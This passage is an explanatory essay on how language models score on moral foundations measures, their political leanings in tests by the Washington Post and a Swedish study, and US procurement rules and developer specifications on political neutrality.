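A change in the training text could alter those norms, but probably not by much. Suppose misinformation sites and reputable sites used care words as often as the suspicious and trusted accounts, respectively, did in the tweets about the Brussels bombings. Raising misinformation's share from 10% to 17% would then raise the overall rate of care words from 6.1% to 6.3%. The effect on a whole training set would be smaller, because news is only one part of it.

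Blocking alone is also unlikely to cause a large shift to the political right, if Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's ratings-based figures are correct. If all the left-leaning and right-leaning documents in Dolma 3, OLMo 3's main pretraining set, came from rated news outlets, and 19.6% of the left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of the right-leaning ones withdrew, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would fall only from 1.77 to about 1.5. A gap in blocking rates as wide as the one between the centre-left and far-right outlets in the smaller American study could bring the ratio close to 1.

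The words associated with particular groups could change more. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for words that appeared in the same sentence more often on strongly partisan sites than on balanced ones. "Immigrant" appeared with "detention" on the left and with "illegal" on the right. "Transgender" appeared with "rights" on the left and with "children" and "school" on the right. If liberals and conservatives differ mainly over who the victims are, these pairings reflect more of the disagreement than any count of care words would. A model trained on more text from both sides and less from the middle would be exposed to more of both sets of associations. Its post-training would then largely determine which of them reached the user.

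False reports can also change a model's moral judgments without changing its norms. If a model has learned from unreliable sites that a safe vaccine injures children, it might condemn the doctor who gives it by applying the rule against harming children that almost everyone accepts. Turiel's side made the same point about the widow who eats fish.

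## Moral foundations questionnaires given to language models

Psychologists wrote the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Moral Foundations Vignettes for people, but language models can answer them too. Researchers have compared models' scores with those of Americans in general, liberals and conservatives, and people in 48 countries. Most models look more liberal than the average American on the vignettes, but several have looked more conservative on the questionnaire. This discrepancy is probably due more to the tests than to the models.

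### Ratings of the vignettes

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 vignettes to 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In one for authority, a girl ignores her father's orders by taking the car after her curfew. The models rated how wrong each act was, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Kirgis sent every vignette as a separate request, so that their order could not affect the answers, and averaged ten answers for most models. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, Kirgis instead used the probabilities that the model gave to its three likeliest ratings:

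expected rating = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃

Here *s* is a rating and *p* is its probability. A model with a 70% chance of answering 2, a 20% chance of answering 3 and a 10% chance of answering 1 has an expected rating of 2.1. Kirgis then subtracted the average human rating of each vignette and averaged the differences for each foundation and company.

The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less bad. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human ratings than the more capable and recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For almost every company, larger models were further from the human ratings than smaller ones.

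This trend is weak evidence about the effect of size itself, because it comes from the positions of 21 models on a chart, and a company's larger models are often newer and post-trained differently. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai and colleagues, 2023), an early study, found the reverse. According to Yu and colleagues, larger models in that study matched people's moral and political values more closely. All of Kirgis's models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not have continued.

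Kirgis describes the sample of human raters as nationally representative, but their ratings come from the original vignette study, published in 2015, which covered only Americans aged 18 to 40. Younger Americans tend to be more liberal, so the models might have differed even more from the average of a sample of all ages.

Careless answers from people could also create part of the pattern. If 10% of respondents picked ratings at random, averaging 2, an act that everyone else rates 0.5 would average 0.65, and one that everyone else rates 3.5 would average 3.35. A model that never answers at random would then look too lenient about the mild act and too severe about the serious one. Blumenau and Lauderdale found that people consider loyalty and authority violations milder, on average, than care and fairness violations, so careless answers would make such a model look liberal. But they can't explain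 the sanctity result. People rate sanctity violations as serious, so careless answers should make models look too severe about them, yet the models were more lenient than people. Sanctity is therefore the best evidence in Kirgis's data of a real difference between models and people.

Kirgis's data do not show where in training the differences arise. Models from the same company had similar profiles, which could be an effect of post-training, but a company's models may also share pretraining text. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies deliberately train for. For example, the employee who jokes about his company's bad year may be telling the truth.

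Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, gave 90 vignettes to six models, including the French model Mistral and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. All six rated care and fairness violations as worse than violations of the binding foundations, by 0.53 points (Grok 3) to 0.93 points (Claude) on the same scale. This gap doesn't establish a liberal lean, because the study had no human ratings for comparison and people also consider care and fairness violations worse than loyalty and authority violations. The models' descriptions of themselves are more suggestive of a lean, since 21 of 30 replies were progressive and 5 were moderate when the researchers asked each model to sum up the politics of its own answers.

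The two studies agree about some companies but not others. Grok was relatively close to the human ratings in Kirgis's study and had the smallest gap between the two groups of foundations in Oliver and colleagues' study. DeepSeek was also close to the human ratings but had the second-largest gap. The findings on sanctity are compatible, although Oliver and colleagues describe the models as sensitive to sanctity violations and Kirgis found them more lenient than people. For example, a model can rate a vignette in which a man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it as very wrong and still be less severe than the average person.

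### Agreement with the questionnaire's statements

In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) gave four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the agreement statements from the second of the 2009 surveys instead of vignettes. They compared the models' answers with those of the original volunteers and found no consistent liberal or conservative lean. The models agreed with the statements for every foundation more strongly than people did, exceeding liberals by an average of 0.88 points and conservatives by 0.70 on a six-point scale.

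The models' pattern of scores across the foundations was nevertheless closer to the conservatives'. If we subtract those average differences, the models differ from conservatives by at most 0.27 points on any foundation, and from liberals by up to 0.81. When the researchers told the models to answer as a conservative would, only the fairness score changed significantly. An earlier study, *AI Psychometrics*, likewise found that models gave more weight to authority, loyalty and sanctity than politically moderate Americans did.

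A tendency to agree with questionnaire items could produce both results. A model that answered 4 out of 5 on every item of the standard questionnaire would score 24 out of 30 on each foundation. That is about 4 points higher than moderate Americans score on care and fairness, 8 points higher on loyalty and authority, and 11 points higher on sanctity. The theory identifies conservatives by how evenly they weigh the five foundations, so a model that agrees with everything will look conservative.

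Smith-Vaniz and colleagues mention this habit as a possible explanation but did not test it. Negated versions of the statements, like those Ceron and colleagues used, would have helped test it. The researchers also prompted the models to answer on a scale from 0 to 5, while the paper describes scores from 1 to 6. If they did not convert all the scores in the same way, the models' scores could be a full point too high. That would change their overall level but not the shape of the profile.

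Differences between the models tested probably don't explain the whole conflict with Kirgis's results, because both studies tested Claude 3.5 Haiku. But Smith-Vaniz and colleagues combined its answers with those of three other models, so we can't compare its two profiles directly.

### Whether a model has a stable moral profile

A model that generally weighs loyalty heavily should do so on both the questionnaire and the vignettes. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave both to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. According to Oliver and colleagues' summary, the two sets of scores did not correlate. People's questionnaire scores moderately predict their vignette ratings, so people are inconsistent too, but less so than the models.

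"Hypocrite" is a loaded word, since it implies that the model holds a principle and breaks it. A simpler explanation is that little of what the questionnaire measured in these two models carried over to particular cases. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Oliver and colleagues also cite research by Ji and colleagues in which neither instrument predicted how a model would choose between conflicting moral statements.

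A model can fail such a test even if it gives the same answers every time. Oliver and colleagues gave models their 90 vignettes five times, in different orders, and calculated the intraclass correlation. This is 1 if a model gives each vignette the same rating every time, and about 0 if its ratings of one vignette are no more alike than its ratings of different ones. The correlation was 0.77 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For Gemini's loyalty ratings it was only 0.05, so the ratings from one run are almost useless for predicting which loyalty violations the model will rate as worse in the next.

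Those figures cover repeated runs with the same instructions, and changing the instructions adds more variation. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues revised their prompt several times because Claude refused to answer or added unwanted explanations, and ChatGPT gave answers near the middle of the scale on controversial subjects such as gender roles. If a prompt forces a model to give a number when it would otherwise decline, that number may not resemble any answer it gives users. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) also cites a study by Aksoy in which answers to the MFQ-2 varied notably across eight languages.

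### Probes and steering

A model's test answers could be unreliable even if it has learned to distinguish the foundations well. To check, some researchers examine the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. They often use a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The *h* values come from the model, and the probe learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples. A score above zero might indicate that a sentence is about loyalty. The weights also define a direction in the model's internal space. Researchers can compare two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

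In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each of the six foundations, including liberty, on small base models from the Allen Institute for AI. Each probe learned to distinguish 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones with a similar topic and structure. In the main model, every probe reached 100% accuracy on new sentences in at least one layer, though each foundation had at most 16 new sentences.

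The six directions had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six probes trained in the same way on other concepts, such as tense and sentiment. So the model represents the foundations separately, but with something in common. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that what they share may be emotional charge, since sentences about moral violations tend to be more upsetting than sentences about tense.

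The directions did not divide into individualizing and binding foundations. At one representative layer, the average cosine was about 0.26 both within the two groups and between them, and loyalty was closer to liberty (0.32) than to sanctity (0.24). The statistical test for the division is very weak because six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in ten. Still, the predicted division never ranked higher than fourth of the ten at any layer. Atari and colleagues also did not find it among people in most of the countries they studied.

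Probes show what information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it. For that, researchers use steering, which changes the internal numbers while the model is answering:

h′ = h + αv

Here *v* is the direction for a foundation and α sets how hard to push, with a negative value pushing the opposite way. Yu and colleagues used this method to raise and lower models' MFQ-2 scores. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score changed almost linearly with α. Post-training made the Qwen models two to four times harder to steer, but made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B easier.

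This result supports the questionnaire more than the result for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 does. Yu and colleagues found their directions using vignettes, and pushing the models along those directions changed their answers to abstract statements, so the vignettes and the questionnaire must have something in common inside these models. It is unknown whether the same directions affect the advice a model gives, for example to someone who asks whether to report a colleague.

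Yu and colleagues go too far when they also argue that the separate directions support moral pluralism over the theory that all moral judgment rests on harm. Psychologists wrote each vignette to fit one foundation, so the categories were already in the material. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for non-moral concepts were just as accurate as those for the foundations. A model could easily tell a story about treason from one about a dirty swimming pool even if people condemned both because they seemed harmful.

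In the same study, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many narrower features. In the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, the features most closely related to care included separate ones for physical suffering and emotional distress. People's ratings of the vignettes had split care in the same way.

### Models that answer as liberals or conservatives

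Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, assigned GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT models a liberal or conservative identity and asked them to justify moral verdicts. The models used more language from the foundations associated with their assigned identity.

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues tested whether the size of the difference is also realistic. They told four models to answer as a liberal or a conservative, then tried 14 detailed personas for each side, based on Pew Research Center data about which traits go with which politics. The personas include a conservative 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in a small town in Iowa and a liberal 35-year-old atheist urban planner in Seattle.

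We can calculate the gap between the two sides in each condition from the differences the researchers report. A positive number means conservatives scored higher.

| Foundation | People in the 2009 survey | Models told only the ideology | Models given personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.55 | 0.03 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | −0.67 | −0.14 | −0.32 |
| Loyalty | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.58 |
| Authority | 0.82 | 1.55 | 2.74 |
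| Sanctity | 1.04 | 1.50 | 2.57 |

When given personas, the models made the gap in authority more than three times as large as it was among people, and the gap in loyalty more than five times as large. They shrank the gaps in care and fairness by about half or more. The simulated conservatives also agreed strongly with the care and fairness statements, which again looks like a tendency to agree.

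The prompts caused some of the exaggeration. The researchers built many of the personas from nearly all the traits that Pew associates with one side, and few real conservatives have all of them. The survey's conservatives also included people who called themselves only slightly conservative. But the gaps in the binding foundations were too large even when the prompt named only an ideology.

People make a similar mistake. In 2012, Graham, Nosek and Haidt had Americans complete the questionnaire either for themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. Participants across the political spectrum knew which side cared more about which foundation, but they exaggerated the differences. Liberals were the least accurate, and their largest errors came from underestimating how much conservatives care about harm and fairness. The models seem to have learned the stereotype that conservatives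 are obedient and pious, but not the stereotype that they are heartless. The first stereotype may come from what people write about their political opponents, although neither study can show this.

### Models given a moral outlook

In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) reversed the procedure by giving models a moral outlook and measuring their resulting politics. They tested 12 models, the newest being GPT-5.2 from December 2025. For each foundation, they told a model that it had either agreed or disagreed with the questionnaire's items. The model then took the Political Compass test, as Feng and colleagues' models had.

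The table shows the average difference between endorsing and rejecting each foundation, on scales from −10 to 10. Negative numbers are movements toward the economic left or social liberty, and positive numbers toward the economic right or social authority. In the last two columns, the model played a political strategist and chose answers to attract a voter with that outlook.

| Foundation | Economic, own answers | Social, own answers | Economic, as strategist | Social, as strategist |
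|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 | −7.39 | −5.31 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 | −8.44 | −5.57 |
| Loyalty | 1.81 | 5.36 | 1.91 | 8.34 |
| Authority | 2.90 | 6.80 | 3.64 | 9.28 |
| Sanctity | 0.61 | 4.83 | 1.15 | 7.09 |

The models' answers shifted in directions that match the survey evidence well. Kivikangas and colleagues found that care and fairness were more closely tied to economic views, and the binding foundations to social views.

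Among people, authority is much more strongly correlated with politics than care is, but when models gave their own answers, they moved an average of 7.9 points for care and 7.6 for authority. Concern about suffering is a weak predictor of a person's politics, yet the models treated it as a strong sign of being on the left. The method encourages this, because someone who disagrees with every statement about care is not typical of conservatives or of any other group.

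Yuan and colleagues compared models with people only on utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall benefit, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. They recruited 100 people and compared groups of 30. People who endorsed utilitarian choices were 0.8 points further to the economic right than those who rejected them, and 1.9 points further toward social authority. The corresponding shifts for models were 2.4 and 2.0 points, so the economic shift was three times as large as the difference among people and the social shift was about the same. However, groups of 30 are too small to measure either difference among people precisely.

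The strategist's answers were more extreme than the model's own on all five foundations. A campaign that used such a model to predict what religious or patriotic voters want could adopt a more authoritarian programme than those voters would choose.

### Estimates of other countries' morals

Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari tested whether models know what people value outside the United States. Their study, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. They asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each of 48 countries would respond to statements about the six foundations in the MFQ-2. They then compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, explains that they measured the overall error for a country as a distance:

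distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²]

Here *m* is the model's estimate for a foundation and *h* is the average among people. The distance was greatest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in other countries, including Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Across countries, they generally overestimated care and underestimated sanctity.

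The researchers also collected answers from another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, and prompted the models in local languages such as Arabic and Urdu. The models still underestimated moral concern outside the West, so using English was not the main problem. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the six foundations with the seven parts of Curry's theory of morality as cooperation, using data from 63 countries.

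The researchers compare this to people's tendency to attribute more good qualities to groups like their own than to outsiders. A simpler explanation is that models underestimate the differences between countries. Given the sanctity scores in Atari and colleagues' earlier survey, a model that estimated 3.3 for both Ireland and Egypt would overestimate the Irish score by 0.8 and underestimate the Egyptian score by 0.9 without favouring either country. The human averages also depend on how readily people in each country agree with survey statements, which a model would have to predict as well. The estimates would be no more useful if the simpler explanation were correct. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail concludes that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models.

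Models exaggerate the differences between American parties, but they may understate the differences between countries. The available text may explain both errors. Americans write a lot about how liberals and conservatives differ, while English-language text contains far less about what ordinary Moroccans or Indonesians consider wrong. Atari told Dolan that models may be more accurate for countries with greater press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. That would fit this explanation, but these countries are also rich and Western, so press freedom may not be the reason.

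## Political neutrality rules and the choice of whose values a model serves

Open training sets contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text, and most models judge violations of the binding foundations less harshly than Americans do. Whether either pattern is a fault depends on whose values a model should reflect. The US government has partly answered that question for the models it buys.

### The executive order and its guidance

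*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under the first, truth-seeking, a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

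The order gives three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in its images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, but made them for other races. A third answered that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Many liberals would also call these mistakes. But the order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI, and Americans disagree about both along party lines. The order gives no example of right-wing dogma, although its general wording would cover it.

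Read literally, the rule does not cover most of the bias that researchers have measured. It forbids only judgments that developers encode intentionally, and a model can pick up a political lean from its pretraining text without anyone intending it. The order also lets vendors disclose ideological judgments by publishing a model's specifications, test results or system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). A vendor could therefore argue that an openly partisan model complies, though the order's demand for nonpartisan tools suggests that it does not.

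The White House budget director then issued instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and performs, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask how the developer trained the model, what instructions on contested questions its system prompt contains, and for the results of bias tests, such as tests with pairs of prompts. For example, a tester might use one prompt to ask for the case for stricter gun laws and another to ask for the case against, then compare the quality of the two answers. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement rules. The guidance expires after two years unless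 the budget office extends it.

By October 2026, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, were applying the order differently. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language and stated in a covering memo that compliance was mandatory. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA's new contract clause drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and asks only for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. However, the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time.

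Many contractors resell or host models that other companies built, and a trade coalition had told the GSA that contractors cannot "as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Civil liberties groups were more worried about who would define the terms. In Will's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation points out that people disagree about what counts as ideological content, so an official could use the label to exclude a vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the pared-back clause less open to political use, but thinks an administration could still interpret even "objectivity" to suit its agenda.

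Hickok (2026) makes the opposite objection, arguing that the budget office's guidance is too weak because vendors evaluate themselves and existing contracts get little scrutiny. Both objections can be right, since an agency that relies on a vendor's own tests may miss real political bias, while one that runs its own tests has to decide what counts as a neutral answer.

### What developers ask of their models

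OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, bases the spec on five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and transparent, support human agency, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms.

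The 2025 Spec had more specific rules for contested subjects. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" and a rule about presenting perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Both were user-level rules, so users could ask for something else. Another rule barred the model from helping with targeted manipulation of political views. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* adds that developers could not present products built on OpenAI's models as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the old and new versions similar in both philosophy and practice.

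Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that sets out the values it wants its Claude models to hold. A spokesman told the Washington Post that the company trains Claude "to treat different political viewpoints equally" and tests for bias before every launch (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Equal treatment is a narrower aim than having no political lean. A model could write equally good essays for and against gun control and still favour one side when a user asks what the government should do.

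### Two tests with different results

Schaul tested how well such promises hold up. In June 2026, he asked six models more than two dozen political questions, using a set that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had designed to resemble real users' questions. Each answer could be at most 30 words. A reporter marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Schaul also asked each question five times and had a language model classify the answers. This classifier agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases, and the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable.

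OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care. Google's Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on "conservative principles", leaned left. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* notes that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matches the public stance of its owner, Elon Musk. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers.

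Researchers led by Sweden's Chalmers University of Technology reached a milder conclusion before the country's election in September. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) assembled 107 policy proposals, mostly from websites that help Swedes choose a party. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as a policy brief or an Instagram caption, and three framings (neutral, positive and negative), making 24,717 prompts for each of six models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each resulting text from 2 (full support for the proposal) to −2 (full opposition).

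The researchers then averaged the ratings of the neutrally framed texts to get each model's position on each issue, and compared it with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the proposals:

distance = average of |model's position − party's position|

All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Grok was practically as close to the centre-right Moderates. It also differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender. For example, it scored 1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presents Grok as the only exception.

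The table compares the tests. The last column counts the proposals on which at least half of a model's texts were neutral or balanced.

| Developer | Model in the Post's test | Only left-leaning arguments | Model in the Swedish study | Mostly neutral texts (of 107 proposals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 80% | GPT Chat Latest | 77 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 70% | V4 Pro | 11 |
| Gab | Arya | 50% | – | – |
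| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 40% | Grok 4.3 | 9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 |
| Mistral AI | – | – | Mistral Large | 22 |

OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the Post's test and the most balanced in the Swedish study. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, and they also set different length limits. The Swedish study allowed several hundred words, while the Post allowed 30, which may lead a model to give a conclusion and leave out the other side. Anthropic made this complaint about the Post's test, but the word limit cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini's answers covered both sides in 30 words almost every time. Schaul also tested the models directly, without the system prompts that companies add to their chatbots, which may be why OpenAI and Google could not reproduce his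 results.

The country matters too. Bruinsma and colleagues cite US research with a similar design, in which every model leaned toward the Democrats, so writing tasks alone do not remove the lean. Support for tax-funded health care puts a model on the left in the United States, but it is a much weaker sign of party in Sweden, where taxes already pay for most care. The result in Denmark was somewhere in between. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) reports that popular models were centrist or left of centre on a Danish voter questionnaire, and that they favoured certain parties when asked whom to vote for.

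The Swedish measure can also make a model look centrist when it isn't. Suppose a party takes each of the four possible positions, −2, −1, 1 and 2, equally often. A model that writes only neutral text, and so always scores 0, will be at an average distance of (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) ÷ 4 = 1.5 from that party. A model that mildly supports every proposal, and so always scores 1, will be at an average distance of (3 + 2 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4, which is also 1.5. All the distances in the study lie between 1.45 and 1.92. They would be similar if the models had no politics and simply agreed with whatever they were asked to write about.

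The results show signs of such a habit. Apart from Grok, the models averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although the first proposal is progressive and the second conservative. No model mostly opposed any proposal in the neutral condition. The prompts encouraged agreement, since the researchers' example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro. This doesn't undermine the finding about Grok, because a general habit of agreeing cannot explain why Grok opposed a third legal gender and strongly supported the repeal.

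The study also shows why pairs of opposing prompts are not enough to detect a political lean. The models argued for a proposal 83% to 93% of the time when told to, and against one 97% to 99% of the time. Grok followed instructions in both directions about as well as the others, so it would probably have passed a test of equal treatment, even though its default answers were more conservative.

The Post's test has its own weakness in how it sorts answers into left and right. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. A model that simply answered no would presumably count as left-leaning, though many conservatives would agree with it. The Decoder adds that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus. The percentages would also fit a set of 30 questions, and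 the gap between Claude and Grok would then be a single question. Still, an 80% share of exclusively left-leaning answers is too large to blame on a few badly chosen questions. The models probably do lean left by American standards, but less in normal use than the Post's figures suggest.

### Matching a population

One way to choose a model's values is to survey the public. This has democratic appeal because a survey, unlike training text, can count each person once. It also gives developers a target they can measure.

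The difficulty starts when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people rate an act 0, for not wrong at all, and 40% rate it 4, for extremely wrong. The mean is:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

A model that calls the act moderately wrong matches the average rating but agrees with nobody. In a second population, 40% of people rate the act 1 and 60% rate it 2, so the mean is again 1.6, but the model's answer is close to everyone's. Kirgis's comparison of models with average human ratings would give the same result for both populations.

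The model could instead adopt the majority's view and always answer 0, which ignores the other 40% of people. Or it could answer 0 in 60% of conversations and 4 in the rest. Its answers would then match the population exactly, but the answer each user got would depend on chance.

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured how well models reproduce such a spread of opinion. They took 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, the forum that also supplied many of the situations in Social Chemistry. One poster asked whether it was okay not to pay for a brother's graduate school. The researchers had a language model rewrite the posts to remove the forum's style, so that the tested models would be less likely to recall the original replies. They then asked each model for as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had given, about 32 on average, and calculated:

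gap = |share of people who found the act acceptable − share of the model's answers that did|

The average gap was 0.25 for OpenAI's models and 0.28 for Anthropic's. Models did well where people agreed and worst where people split almost evenly, where the gap for OpenAI's models was about 0.34. If people divide 50 to 50, a gap of that size means the model gives one verdict about 84% of the time. Pooling answers from several companies' models reduced the gap on these dilemmas only to about 0.3. Russo and colleagues point out that people probably need advice most on the divisive cases, since few have to ask whether stealing candy from a toddler is wrong.

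The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in people's and models' explanations into 60 categories. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the top ten were the same on both lists, so the models mostly cited values that are also common among people, but they mentioned rarer ones less often.

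Some of this difference comes from comparing one model with many people, since a single person who explained the same verdict 32 times would also repeat themselves. The models, including GPT-4o mini and o1, are also no longer current.

The researchers narrowed the gap by giving the model a different set of values each time. They counted how often people mentioned each value overall and in each kind of dilemma, drew a profile at random from a distribution based on those counts, and prompted the model to reason from that profile. This improved the model's match with people by 64.3% and increased the diversity of its values by 13.1%. A developer who wants a model to reflect a population can get much closer with prompting alone.

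A model that matches a population's values still has to match the right population. Loyalty, authority and sanctity were not among the forum users' ten most common values, although respect, which overlaps with authority, was. A model that matched these users perfectly would probably disappoint a Southern Baptist congregation. It would also disappoint most Egyptians, judging by their sanctity scores.

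A majority can also be wrong. Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, according to the Gallup polls Schaul cites, so a model matched to majority opinion should support it too. Someone who thinks executions are unjust has no reason to accept that answer just because most people agree with it.

### Representing the range of views

A model can avoid choosing between the 60% and the 40% by describing both views, including why most people see nothing wrong with the act and why a large minority strongly condemn it. Nobody has to accept the other side's verdict, and users who hadn't heard the minority's reasons would learn them.

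In the Dartmouth and Stanford study that supplied the Post's questions, a nationally representative sample of 10,000 Americans rated models' answers. According to Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, they preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party. Hall was surprised that other models had not caught up with Gemini.

But someone has to decide which views belong in the range. Gemini's argument for conquest was that new territory could strengthen the American economy. Few people would object if the model left that argument out, and presenting it beside the objections makes the question seem more open than it is. Leaving out all unpopular views, though, would have excluded many past moral reformers. Giving views equal space can also mislead readers by making a 95-to-5 split look even.

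Schaul reports that many scholars think true neutrality is impossible because a middle position is still a position and tends to benefit the stronger side. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan adds that neutrality is only one of the values people care about, and she worries more about harm to vulnerable groups. These are good reasons to treat balance as a choice that reflects values, though a balanced answer is still less partisan than a one-sided one.

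Balance also works better for answers than for actions. An assistant that manages someone's email must either send an angry reply or not. A model that moderates a forum can explain both sides of a dispute over a post, but it still has to delete the post or leave it up.

### Following the user

A model could help each user reason from their own values, whether they belong to the 40% who condemn the act or the other 60%. No company would then have to decide what is right for hundreds of millions of people. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the default ChatGPT should be as neutral as possible, but that the solution was to let people personalize it, since they mean different things by "neutral".

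OpenAI explains its reasoning in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Models follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in a set order of priority, even when some people might disagree with the result. OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The company says it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. The executive order likewise permits partisan judgments when a user prompts them.

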